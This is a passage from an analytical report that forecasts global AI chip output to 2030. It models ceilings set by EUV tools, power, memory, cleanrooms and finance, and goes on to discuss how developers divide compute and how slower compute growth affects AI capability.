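Chipmakers can make 7-nanometre chips with DUV tools alone, as Chinese manufacturers do. Patel's interviewer suggested using old 7-nanometre lines for AI and thought they might add 50 to 100 gigawatts a year. He pointed out that a Blackwell GPU is only about three times as fast as the A100, Nvidia's 7-nanometre chip from 2020, when both use 16-bit numbers. Some of that gain came from better design, which Nvidia could reuse on an older process.

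Patel thinks this could happen if computing becomes valuable enough, but considers it unlikely. He objects that arithmetic speed understates the gap. Large AI models run on many chips at once, and data moves much more slowly between chips than within them:

| Where the data moves | Approximate speed |
|---|---|
| Within a chip | Tens to hundreds of terabytes a second |
| Between chips in a rack | About 1 terabyte a second |
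| Between racks | About 0.1 terabytes a second |

With smaller transistors, each chip can do more computing, so less data has to cross the slow links between chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, ran one of its models on 160 GPUs at a time. He estimates that when such models produce text quickly, at 100 tokens (word fragments) a second, Blackwell performs about 20 times as well as Hopper, the H100's generation, although its arithmetic is only two or three times as fast.

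Hopper and Blackwell use the same generation of manufacturing process, so the difference between them must come mostly from design and networking. The example therefore doesn't show what a 7-nanometre chip would lose. Nvidia could build some of those improvements into a new 7-nanometre chip, as Patel accepts, but not all of them. The penalty is probably well below a factor of 20 but above the factor of two that the interviewer suggested.

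Counting gigawatts would overstate the benefit of switching processors to 7-nanometre lines that don't use EUV. A gigawatt of Rubin takes 2 million EUV passes, of which about 0.8 to 0.9 million are for memory. If the processors needed no EUV, the same tools could support more than twice as many gigawatts, but each gigawatt would do much less computing. The chips would still need HBM, packaging and electricity, and other customers would have to give up the 7-nanometre lines. The switch would therefore help only if EUV for processors were much scarcer than everything else.

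DUV can pattern some layers of today's finer chips through multi-patterning, in which several DUV exposures, with other process steps between them, replace one EUV exposure. But DRAM makers are replacing multi-patterning with single EUV exposures because it costs less, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said, according to Benzinga's transcript. Each DRAM wafer will therefore probably need more EUV exposures in 2030 than today.

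### 3D DRAM and new kinds of lithography

DRAM makers plan to shrink the area of a memory cell from 6F² to 4F², where F is the width of the smallest feature. This would fit up to 50% more cells into the same space. They eventually plan to stack cells in 3D DRAM, where one EUV pass could help form many layers at once.

Patel expects 3D DRAM by the end of this decade or early in the next. It would sharply reduce the need for EUV, but memory makers would have to refit their fabs with a different mix of other tools, especially for depositing and etching material. Even if the first 3D DRAM goes on sale in 2029, it will make up only a small share of production in 2030.

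China can't buy EUV tools from ASML and is trying to develop its own. Patel expects China to have working tools by 2030 but not to make them in volume. ASML had EUV working in some form in the early 2010s and needed another five to seven years to make the tools reliable enough for mass production.

He is more confident about DUV and thinks China will have a fully domestic tool by 2030. He guesses China could build around 100 a year by then, though he calls any estimate "a shot in the dark". These tools could increase China's output of 7-nanometre AI chips but would have little effect on the EUV limit elsewhere.

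Some companies want to use particle accelerators to generate EUV light or X-rays. According to Semiconductor Engineering, researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory are developing lasers for the current type of EUV light source, and they believe these lasers could be 5 to 10 times as efficient as today's. Neither approach is close enough to production to affect a 2030 forecast.

### Whether money would bring more tools

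ASML's third-quarter EUV sales averaged about $270 million per tool, a little below Patel's range of $300–400 million. Kearl describes each tool as "multi‑billion‑dollar", which is far too high. A tool that lasts ten years can print the wafers for nearly 3 gigawatts of chips. If a gigawatt costs $50 billion, as Patel estimates, the tool accounts for about 0.2% of the cost, so AI companies could easily pay more for it.

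ASML has traditionally raised prices only as its tools improved, but it is now charging more for the value they provide. Dassen said in October that ASML had finished price negotiations with its main customers, and that the increases would begin to show in 2027 and take full effect in 2028. Higher prices increase ASML's profits but don't by themselves increase the number of tools it makes.

Patel suggests that an investor could offer ASML a billion dollars for the right to buy ten tools in two years, then resell that right once chipmakers realise how scarce tools are. He doubts ASML would agree, but thinks the offer might at least signal higher demand. He attributes much of the slow growth to suppliers who don't believe in that demand. He says each company in the chain builds somewhat less than its customers ask for, so the shortfall grows from one supplier to the next.

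ASML is now getting that signal without an investor, because AI companies are signing long contracts with chipmakers, who can then give ASML forecasts for several years. Dassen said ASML was already preparing for 110 tools in 2028 without having orders for all of them. Confidence in future demand therefore seems to increase supply, and prepayments could help small suppliers that can't finance an expansion themselves.

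The next increase will probably be harder. Fouquet said both 30% increases fit into ASML's existing cleanrooms, but going far beyond 110 tools a year may require new buildings and more optics from Zeiss. Money committed in 2027 might therefore not add many tools before 2029 or 2030.

### The other tools

About 70% of an N3 wafer's lithography steps use DUV. ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion DUV tools in 2026, roughly as many as in 2025. Immersion tools put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. ASML said production started slowly because it had expected much weaker demand. It now plans 30% more for 2027 and is studying another 30% for 2028, the same increases as for EUV. October's warning about insufficient supply also covered these tools, so a DUV shortage could leave some EUV capacity unused.

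Most of the remaining steps use deposition, etching or inspection tools. Patel calls these tools bottlenecks too, but says their makers have simpler supply chains than ASML. He gives no figures for how fast these makers are expanding.

SEMI expects spending on all equipment for 300 mm fabs to grow by about 15% a year from 2026 to 2029, when it would reach $227 billion. That growth rate is half the rate at which ASML plans to increase EUV output in 2027. But the forecast is for what chipmakers will spend, and toolmakers may be able to supply more.

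Demand for inspection tools is rising because advanced chips need more checks. ASML expects its sales of non-EUV equipment, including inspection tools, to grow by about 25% in 2026. EUV also depends on masks and light-sensitive chemicals. Blank EUV masks cost about $100,000 each, mainly because so many have defects. Their makers are investing in more capacity.

None of this shows that other equipment is scarcer than EUV machines, but there is much less evidence about other equipment than about EUV. The equipment ceiling below is based on EUV machines alone, so it will be too high if the supply of another type of tool falls behind.

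### The equipment ceiling from 2026 to 2030

For each year, the ceiling is

$$G = \frac{T \times v \times 7{,}884 \times s}{e}$$

where $T$ is the number of EUV tools in place at the start of the year, $v$ is their average speed in wafers an hour, 7,884 is the number of hours a tool runs in a year, $s$ is AI's share of EUV time, and $e$ is the number of passes per gigawatt.

| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
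|---|---|---|---|
| Tools at the start of 2026 | 250 | 275 | 300 |
| Deliveries, 2026 to 2029 | 65, 85, 85, 85 | 65, 85, 110, 120 | 65, 85, 120, 150 |
| Speed of tools in place before 2026 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Speed of tools delivered in 2026, 2027 and later | 75 | 90, 100, 110 | 100, 110, 120 |
| AI's share of EUV time | 30% throughout | One third, rising to 55% | 40%, rising to 60% |
| Passes per gigawatt, millions | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

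The central shares are the same as AI's shares of DRAM capacity in the memory ceiling. The speeds of new tools are guesses that follow the improvements in ASML's ratings. In the central case, passes per gigawatt stay at 2 million because opposing changes roughly cancel out. Chips will need more memory and each DRAM wafer more EUV passes, but each wafer will also hold more bits, and better yields will reduce the number of logic wafers. Rounded to the nearest five, the results are:

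| Equipment ceiling, GW of new AI chips a year | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| Central | 25 | 40 | 60 | 95 | 130 |
| High | 35 | 50 | 75 | 115 | 165 |

The central value for 2026 is not very informative because it is based on a share near AI's current one, which puts it close to actual output.

After 2028, the central estimate of the EUV ceiling rises well above the ceilings for power, memory and cleanroom space, which are between 85 and 95 gigawatts in 2030. EUV tools therefore probably won't be the main limit in 2030, contrary to Patel's forecast. ASML has expanded faster than he expected, its tools are getting faster, and the other inputs may fall well short of the 200 gigawatts a year he has in mind. Reaching that total would take 84% of the world's EUV machine time on the central assumptions.

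This conclusion depends most on AI's share of EUV capacity. If the share stayed at 30%, the 2030 ceiling would be about 70 gigawatts, and EUV would be the tightest limit. The share would have to exceed about 36% for tools to support the 85 gigawatts that cleanrooms allow. AI buyers can raise this share by outbidding phone makers for wafers, but an EUV tool at Intel can't print TSMC's wafers, and chipmakers use some tools for development.

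The years 2027 and 2028 are less certain, because the central equipment ceiling is only 5 to 10 gigawatts above the cleanroom ceiling. ASML's October warning suggests that customers expect to have room for more tools than they can get. ASML gains from that impression while it raises prices, but it also plans to pay for extra capacity, which would be a costly mistake if the demand weren't real.

Late in the decade, even a large increase in ASML's output would raise the ceiling only slowly. If ASML delivered 240 tools in 2029 instead of 120, the 2030 ceiling would rise by about 22%, to 160 gigawatts. ASML will update its long-term plans on 10 June 2027, early enough for forecasters to revise the deliveries assumed here for 2028 and 2029.

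## Combining the ceilings into a forecast to 2030

The table below compares the four ceilings in gigawatts of new AI chips a year. Each cell gives the central estimate with the low and high cases in brackets, and bold marks the lowest central value in each year. The last column gives the lowest of the four ceilings, taken separately for each case.

| | Power | Memory | Cleanroom (logic) | Equipment | Output |
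|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | **25** (20–30) | 30 (25–40) | **25** (20–30) | **25** (20–35) | 25 (20–30) |
| 2027 | **35** (25–40) | 40 (30–45) | **35** (30–50) | 40 (25–50) | 35 (25–40) |
| 2028 | **50** (30–60) | **50** (30–70) | **50** (30–65) | 60 (30–75) | 50 (30–60) |
| 2029 | 70 (30–85) | **65** (30–100) | **65** (40–80) | 95 (35–115) | 65 (30–80) |
| 2030 | 95 (30–120) | 90 (30–150) | **85** (55–105) | 130 (40–165) | 85 (30–105) |

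The table has no column for packaging, although packaging is one of the limits on output in 2026. Packaging 85 gigawatts of chips in 2030 would take about 2.7 million CoWoS wafers, compared with about 1 million in 2026. That is growth of 28% a year, much slower than in 2025, when TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity.

In the central case, the supply of logic wafers is the tightest limit, or close to it, throughout the period. Power is an equally tight limit in 2027 and 2028, and so is memory in 2028 and 2029. By 2030 the logic ceiling is the lowest, but only by 5 gigawatts, which is no more than the rounding in these estimates. It is also one of the easier ceilings to raise, because a fab that TSMC decides to build in early 2027 could still produce some wafers by 2030.

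### How firm the crossing years are

The next table changes one uncertain assumption at a time and leaves the rest of the central case alone.

| Change to the central case | Lowest ceiling | Output in 2028 | Output in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Logic, tied with others until 2029 | 50 | 85 |
| 30,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt, not 50,000 | Power until 2028, then memory | 50 | 90 |
| Twelve-die HBM stacks in Rubin Ultra and later chips | Memory from 2028 | 45 | 70 |
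| AI's share of EUV time stays at 30% | EUV tools from 2027 | 40 | 70 |
| AI's shares of DRAM and EUV time both stay at one third | Memory from 2028 | 40 | 55 |
| On-site power suppliers deliver only what buyers have already ordered | Power from 2027 | 30 | 30 |

Although the number of N3 wafers per gigawatt was the least well explained figure in the conversion, it hardly affects the forecast of total chip output. Cutting it to 30,000 raises the logic ceiling for 2030 to about 145 gigawatts, but memory then limits output to 90 gigawatts. The change matters much more for predicting which input will be scarce.

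AI's share of EUV time has the opposite effect. If it stays at 30%, EUV tools become the limit in 2027, earlier than Patel expects, but if it rises to about 36%, they don't become the limit before 2031. Whether his forecast is right therefore depends on a difference of about six percentage points. Haubert reports that Enverus expects a share of about 30% in 2030, which would support Patel, but AI may already have reached that share in 2026.

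His forecast also depends on AI buyers taking memory supply from phone makers without taking much EUV tool time. But DRAM fabs use EUV tools too, so AI buyers' shares of memory and EUV time should move roughly together. If both shares stay at one third, memory runs short well before EUV tools do.

### Why the best guess is lower than the central case

Taking the lowest of several central estimates gives a forecast that is too high. Suppose three ceilings have the same central estimate, and each is independently as likely to turn out above it as below it. Output can reach that estimate only if all three ceilings turn out above it, and the chance of that is one in eight.

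If the ceilings $C_i$ were independent, the chance that output $G$ exceeds some level $x$ would be

$$P(G > x) = \prod_i P(C_i > x)$$

If each low case for 2030 has a 10% chance of being too high, and each high case has a 10% chance of being too low, the median output is about 50 gigawatts. The median would rise to 85 gigawatts if the ceilings were perfectly correlated.

The ceilings are partly linked. TSMC, memory makers, ASML and engine makers all respond to the same demand for AI chips, and memory and equipment depend on similar shares of supply. But some constraints are unrelated, such as a court case over a gas plant in New Mexico and HBM yields in Korea. About 70 gigawatts is a reasonable single guess for 2030, with a range of 30 to 105. Choosing 70 rather than 60 or 75 is a judgement about how closely the ceilings are linked, which we can't determine from the data.

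### From gigawatts to computing power

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures computing power in H100 equivalents. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, so a million TPU v7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s. The measure leaves out memory speed and networking, and real performance can differ a lot from the specification.

Several estimates of the yearly gain in computing power per watt are close together:

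- *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year while their power needs doubled. The gain per watt is 1.25-fold.
- Epoch AI lists quarterly chip sales with each chip's rated power. Nvidia's and Google's chips sold in late 2022 averaged 0.83 H100 equivalents per kilowatt. By the third quarter of 2024 the average was 1.20, a gain of about 1.23-fold a year.
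- OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts these to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100 equivalents, which implies a gain of about a third each year. Epoch AI had to assume which chips OpenAI was using, so this is partly a calculation from specifications.

Efficiency gains come in jumps. An H100 does 1.8 times as much computation per watt as an A100, and most of the improvement in the average efficiency of the chips Nvidia sold came when the H100 replaced the A100. Sales of the H20, a chip for China with about a seventh of the H100's speed, then pulled that average down in 2024.

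The worked example uses 1.3-fold a year. Growth in the computing power added each year is the growth in gigawatts multiplied by 1.3. Starting from 25 gigawatts in 2026, the yearly growth in gigawatts is

$$g = \left(\frac{G_{2030}}{25}\right)^{1/4} - 1$$

| New AI chips in 2030 | Growth a year in gigawatts | Growth a year in computing power added |
|---|---|---|
| 30 GW | 5% | 1.4-fold |
| 60 GW | 24% | 1.6-fold |
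| 70 GW | 29% | 1.7-fold |
| 85 GW | 36% | 1.8-fold |
| 105 GW | 43% | 1.9-fold |
| 200 GW | 68% | 2.2-fold |

All of these are slower than recent growth. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Even 200 gigawatts in 2030, nearly twice the high case, would be a slowdown.

Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may only reflect the gap between two generations of chips, because Nvidia had booked no Rubin sales by the end of July 2026.

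Counting 8-bit operations probably understates what the newer chips can do. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power in H100 equivalents grew 2.6-fold. Faster memory and connections between chips would help explain the difference, but a forecast in H100 equivalents leaves them out.

### How fast the installed base grows

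Epoch AI estimates that all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 require 30 gigawatts of site power, or 24 gigawatts as measured here. Those chips had the computing power of about 20 million H100s, three times the total a year earlier. Chips sold in 2025 therefore accounted for roughly 13 million H100 equivalents and 13 gigawatts, or about a million H100 equivalents per gigawatt.

The 24-gigawatt figure may be too high. Epoch AI multiplies the rated power of the chips by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking and cooling, but its chip sales page gives a factor of roughly two. With a factor of two, the chips would need 19 gigawatts.

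A 1.3-fold gain puts 2026 chips at 1.3 million H100 equivalents per gigawatt, so 25 gigawatts would add about 33 million. Applying Epoch AI's 2.5-fold growth rate to the 13 million added in 2025 gives the same figure. The match is a useful check because Epoch AI starts from chip companies' revenue, while the 25-gigawatt figure is based mainly on SemiAnalysis's counts of wafers and data centres.

Epoch AI's sales data don't account for hardware retirements, but Epoch AI elsewhere gives a typical lifespan of three to six years. The table uses the central case and an assumed lifespan of five years.

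| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chips, GW | 13 | 25 | 35 | 50 | 65 | 85 |
| Base at year end, GW | 24 | 49 | 83 | 131 | 188 | 260 |
| Computing power added, million H100 equivalents | 13 | 33 | 59 | 110 | 186 | 316 |
| Base at year end, million H100 equivalents | 20 | 53 | 111 | 220 | 400 | 700 |
| Growth of the base in computing power | 3-fold | 2.6-fold | 2.1-fold | 2-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.8-fold |

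The base grows 35-fold in five years, about doubling each year. It reaches 330 million H100 equivalents in the low case and 860 million in the high case. It would reach about 600 million with 70 gigawatts in 2030 and slightly fewer gigawatts than in the central case in 2028 and 2029.

These figures count all delivered chips, including those not yet installed. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100 equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two quarters.

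Retiring old chips makes little difference to total computing power. If chips lasted only three years, the installed base in 2030 would be 23% smaller in gigawatts but only 13% smaller in H100 equivalents, because the retired chips would be the slowest.

The gain per watt matters more. If it is 1.2-fold a year after 2026, the base reaches about 560 million H100 equivalents, compared with about 880 million at 1.4-fold. This difference is as wide as the gap between many published forecasts of chip output, most of which don't state the gain per watt.

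### What the chips would cost

The four ceilings describe what suppliers could make if customers paid for it. At Patel's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, the 85 gigawatts in the central case would cost about $4.3 trillion in 2030, or about 4% of the world's economic output today. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output.

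Money belongs in the minimum rule as a fifth ceiling:

| Growth in AI spending after 2026 | Chips it pays for in 2030, at a constant cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|
| None | 25 GW |
| 20% a year | about 50 GW |
| 36% a year | 85 GW |
| 70% a year | about 210 GW |

The largest cloud companies have raised capital spending by about 70% a year, and the central case assumes that this growth rate roughly halves. Even the slower growth would be hard to finance from their existing businesses. Epoch AI says that capital spending already takes most of their operating profits. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says that spending by five of them was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to fund further growth with borrowing, money from new investors or AI revenue.

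Renting out 260 gigawatts at $10–12 billion per gigawatt per year would bring in $2.6–3.1 trillion a year. Customers would have to pay at least that much for what the chips produce.

Nothing in late 2026 points to a fall in demand. Rents for old GPUs have risen, and a newsletter in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. But spending growth of 20% would put the limit at 50 gigawatts in 2030, below every physical ceiling in the central case. So if the forecast for 2029 and 2030 is too high, I think finance is more likely to be the reason than any single piece of hardware.

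Spending forecasts, by contrast, have so far been too low. Deloitte expected spending on AI data centres to be $400–450 billion in 2026 and about $1 trillion in 2028. The industry is reaching the $1 trillion level about two years early.

### Published forecasts on one definition

Published forecasts for 2030 range from 25 gigawatts to 200, but much of that gap comes from what each one counts.

Enverus forecasts 25 gigawatts, and Haubert reports that it puts 2023 production at about 1.2 gigawatts. In Epoch AI's sales data, the rated power of the Nvidia and Google chips sold that year totals about 1.1 gigawatts, excluding the rest of the server. Enverus therefore almost certainly counts only the chips' power. Its forecast is equivalent to about 35 gigawatts by this report's measure, or 50 using the ratio implied by Epoch AI's larger allowance for the rest of the server.

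| Forecast for 2030 | As published | GW of new AI chips a year, as measured here |
|---|---|---|
| Enverus | 25 (18–35) | 35–50 (25–70) |
| OpenAI's goal, for itself alone | 52 | 42–52 |
| Central case | 85 | 85 |
| Patel's limit from EUV tools | 200 | 60 if AI gets 30% of EUV time, 110 if it gets 55% |

When the Enverus and Patel forecasts use the same definition, they differ by a factor of between one and three instead of eight. The Enverus forecast still looks too low, because 35 to 50 gigawatts in 2030 would mean growth of only 9 to 19% a year from 2026. Growth could be that slow if power or finance runs short, but Enverus bases its forecast on manufacturing.

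OpenAI's goal of a gigawatt a week comes to 52 gigawatts a year, or 42 if Altman means power at the site. Meeting it would take 49 to 61% of the chips in the central case. Patel expects OpenAI to have access to about a quarter of the Blackwell GPUs deployed in 2026. The same share in 2030 would give it 21 gigawatts, or a gigawatt every two and a half weeks. Elon Musk's goal of putting 100 gigawatts a year into space by 2028 or 2029 exceeds the central forecast for the entire world in either year.

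AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in 2025 about very rapid AI progress, has been fairly accurate so far. It projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100 equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027. That path gives about 23 million at the end of 2025 and 51 million at the end of 2026, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million for 2025 and 53 million in the central case for 2026. The forecast started too high, since Epoch AI's figures imply only about 7 million at the end of 2024, but the stock then grew faster than projected and made up the difference.

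In its 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Epoch AI forecast single data centre sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. Sites reached 1 gigawatt about four years early. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and at that pace it would pass 5 gigawatts in 2028.

The study also estimated that chipmakers could supply about 100 million H100 equivalents for a single training run in 2030, with a range of 20 to 400 million. One seventh of the central base would supply 100 million. The study named packaging and HBM as the main limits on chip supply, which was right for 2024 and 2025, but N3 wafers also became a main limit in 2026.

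### Extending trends and adding up plans

Forecasters often assume that the current shortage will last, which can lead to large errors. At the end of 2023, TSMC's packaging lines could process about 174,000 wafers a year, enough for less than 4 gigawatts of Blackwell chips, but the industry delivered about 13 gigawatts of chips in 2025.

Extending the growth rate is just as risky. If the computing power added each year kept growing 2.5-fold annually after 2026, the chips made in 2030 would equal about 1.3 billion H100s. At 3.7 million H100 equivalents per gigawatt, they would draw around 340 gigawatts, more than twice the highest ceiling in the table. Growth has to slow before 2030 unless computing power per watt improves much faster than it has.

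Company plans also mislead, in a direction that depends on where the company is in the supply chain. AI companies announce what they would like to have, and each supplier then builds somewhat less than its customer asks for. If an order passes through four suppliers and each plans for 90% of what its customer wants, the last one builds for

$$0.9^4 \approx 66\%$$

of the original request. Adding up the AI companies' plans therefore gives too many chips. But treating the last supplier's plan as fixed gives too few, because it grows once the supplier believes the orders, as ASML's did during 2026.

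### Figures to watch

The thresholds below are judgements based on the central case, set so that crossing any one of them would change the forecast by more than its rounding.

| Figure | Central case | Raise the forecast | Lower the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's growth in computing power added, 2027 | 1.8-fold a year | Above 2.2-fold | Below 1.5-fold |
| Growth in capital spending at the largest cloud companies, 2027 | About 40% | Above 60% | Below 20% |
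| TSMC's capital budget for 2027 | About $75 billion | Above $90 billion | Below $65 billion |
| ASML's EUV deliveries in 2027 | 21 a quarter | 25 or more | 17 or fewer |
| On-site power for US AI chips, end of 2027 | About 6 GW | Above 8 GW | Below 4.5 GW |
| Rent for an H100 | Above $2 an hour | – | Below $2 for two quarters |

Growth in computing power added is the most direct test. Growth of 2.2-fold in 2027 would mean about 42 gigawatts of new chips instead of 35, and 1.5-fold would mean about 29. The test needs several quarters of data, because computing power added jumps in quarters when a new chip arrives. Google's TPU shipments through Broadcom, which helps produce the chips, rose by about 65% in number between the second and third quarters of 2026 but doubled in computing power. The first quarter of large Rubin shipments will probably bring a similar jump.

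TSMC's budget affects the forecast only at the end of the decade. Based on the earlier estimate of capacity per dollar, an extra $15 billion of spending in 2027 would add about 250,000 wafers a year, enough for 5 gigawatts in 2029 or 2030. A change in ASML's deliveries matters less, unless AI also gets a smaller share of EUV time than expected.

Chip rents help explain changes in the other figures. If rents fall while chip deliveries keep rising faster than expected, supply is catching up and the output forecast can stay as it is. If rents and cloud companies' spending plans fall together, demand has weakened, and the forecaster should replace the physical ceilings with the amount customers are still willing to finance.

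## What scarce compute does to AI progress

In the central case, the computing power of the world's AI chips grows 2.6-fold in 2026 but only 1.8-fold in 2030. How this slowdown affects AI capability depends on which developers get the chips and how they use them. For a few years, a leading developer's computing power can grow much faster than the world total if the developer takes a larger share of it.

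### Who gets the chips

TSMC can't supply everyone, and it favours customers who commit early. By Patel's account, Nvidia placed non-cancellable N3 orders well before Google or Amazon did, and may have paid deposits. Some competing chips were also running late. TSMC checked that Nvidia's suppliers of memory and circuit boards could keep up, then gave Nvidia most of the wafers. Patel's interviewer recalled a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia would have about 70% of N3 capacity in 2027. TSMC also prefers steady growth to fast growth, so Amazon gets wafers for its general-purpose processors more easily than for its Trainium AI chips.

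Google was late to order more TPUs. In the third quarter of 2025, it raised its orders several times in six weeks, largely to supply Anthropic, which was buying about a million TPUs. Use of Google's own models jumped soon afterwards, but when Google asked TSMC for more, TSMC could offer only 5 to 10% extra for 2026. Google now fills some of its data centres with Nvidia GPUs because it can't get enough TPUs. Patel says he pieced this account together from wafer orders and data centre contracts, so the motives in it are partly guesswork.

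OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. Before it had the money to pay for them, OpenAI signed large contracts with many suppliers, including some that had never built a data centre. Anthropic signed for less compute than it thought it could use, because a shortfall in revenue might have bankrupted it. When its revenue grew faster than expected, it had to find capacity at the last minute, at higher prices and from suppliers it would once have avoided.

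Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each leading developer used at the end of 2025, whether it owned or rented the chips:

| Developer | Million H100 equivalents | 90% range | Share of the 20 million sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 1.3–2.2 | 9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | 1.0–2.5 | 8% |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 0.8–1.7 | 6% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 | 0.6–1.6 | 5% |
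| SpaceXAI | 0.6 | 0.6–0.7 | 3% |

In March 2026, Patel estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic each had 2 to 2.5 gigawatts of computing capacity. He expected Anthropic to reach 5 or 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, including the chips that cloud companies use to run its models, and OpenAI to have slightly more. If he is right, Anthropic's caution raised the price it paid for compute more than it reduced the amount it got.

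Anthropic has since become much less cautious. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the prospectus for its share sale lists commitments of $542–567 billion. The prospectus also says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, its main cloud suppliers, could "prioritize their own compute needs", since they compete with it. Anthropic is therefore starting to lease data centres of its own. (These figures come from the October version of the prospectus. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 17 November.)

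### How developers divide their compute

Developers use chips to serve customers, run experiments and train the models they release. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving customers and research in 2025, according to Epoch AI. In 2024, it used more compute for research than for serving customers, and most of the research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

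Anthropic spends even more of its compute on research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at most 27% of the $8.9 billion the company spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers, down from 44% a year earlier. At least 66% went to training, research and internal use, and free users account for the rest.

The true serving share may be higher. Epoch AI estimates that including the chips cloud companies use to run Anthropic's models would add roughly 25% to Anthropic's total. If the $8.9 billion excludes those chips, the serving share is about 40%.

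### How a training run can outgrow the chip supply

The computing power in a developer's largest training run is

$$R = W \times s \times f$$

where $W$ is the computing power of all the world's AI chips, $s$ is the developer's share of it and $f$ is the fraction of that share used for the run. If $W$ doubles in a year while $s$ rises from 10% to 15% and $f$ from 5% to 6%, the run grows by a factor of 2 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 3.6.

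The table shows what would happen if OpenAI and Anthropic both grew fourfold a year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total followed the central case.

| End of year | World, million H100 equivalents | OpenAI's share | OpenAI and Anthropic together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 | 9% | 15% |
| 2026 | 53 | 13% | 22% |
| 2027 | 111 | 25% | 42% |
| 2028 | 220 | 51% | 85% |
| 2029 | 400 | over 100% | over 100% |

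In 2028, everyone else's computing power would have to shrink by half. Google and Meta own their chips and need them, so the two growing companies would have to slow down well before then. In a similar illustration from Epoch AI, the world's total triples every year and the pair reach about 80% of it only after five years. With slower growth in supply, they would hit the limit about two years sooner.

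The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites an estimate that a single AI company owns 10 to 40% of the world's data centre AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google, the largest owner, at about 25%. But Google rents out many of its chips, and DeepMind uses only about 8% of the world's total. Nobody has a 40% share today, but at fourfold growth, OpenAI would pass that level during 2028.

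The fraction $f$ has a limit too, because a developer needs experiments to know what to train and customers to pay for it.

Bengio and colleagues report that on current trends the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power, and that planned US power projects can probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts. After cooling and electrical losses, 4 to 16 gigawatts is enough to run 3 to 13 gigawatts of chips, or 1 to 5% of the 260 gigawatts in service worldwide in the central case. A developer with a tenth of the world's chips would have 26 gigawatts, enough for even the largest of these runs, though it would have to spread the run over several sites.

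Their figures for growth in training compute are harder to reconcile. The summary of their chapter on 2030 says the largest training runs could grow 125-fold by then, which is three years of growth at the recent rate of fivefold a year. The main text says about 3,000-fold, which is five years of growth at that rate. A technical supplement says that current trends lead to 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and that chip production could support 100,000 times GPT-4's compute.

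Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that final training takes a tenth of research compute. If research is half of OpenAI's total compute, OpenAI's final training used about 0.5% of the world's AI computing in 2025. In the central case, the world's total grows 35-fold by 2030, so final training can grow more than that only by taking a larger share.

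| Growth in the largest run, 2025 to 2030 | Growth a year | Share of the world's computing over the year | Share during a four-month run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125-fold | 2.6-fold | 2% | 5% |
| 720-fold (on course for 10,000 times GPT-4) | 3.7-fold | 10% | 30% |
| 3,000-fold | 5-fold | 45% | over 100% |

The chip supply is too small for 3,000-fold growth. For 720-fold growth, one company would need a larger share of the world's chips than Google owns today, and would have to stop almost all its other computing for four months. Growth closer to 125-fold is more realistic. The largest runs would then grow 2.6-fold a year (1.4 doublings), compared with fivefold (2.3 doublings) so far.

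### What slower compute growth does to capability

Whitfill and colleagues measure capability by time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

They model the horizon $Y$ as a function of training compute $C$ and algorithmic efficiency $A$, and assume that efficiency improves through experiments, which use compute $E$:

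$$Y = F(A \times C), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

The parameter $\beta$ captures how much harder new ideas become to find, and $\lambda$ how much extra experiments help. If $E$ grows at a steady rate $g$, the growth rate of $A$ settles at $\lambda g/\beta$. Slower compute growth therefore holds back capability twice, through smaller training runs and through fewer experiments. If training and experiments grow at the same rate, the horizon's growth rate is

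$$g_Y = \gamma \left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g$$

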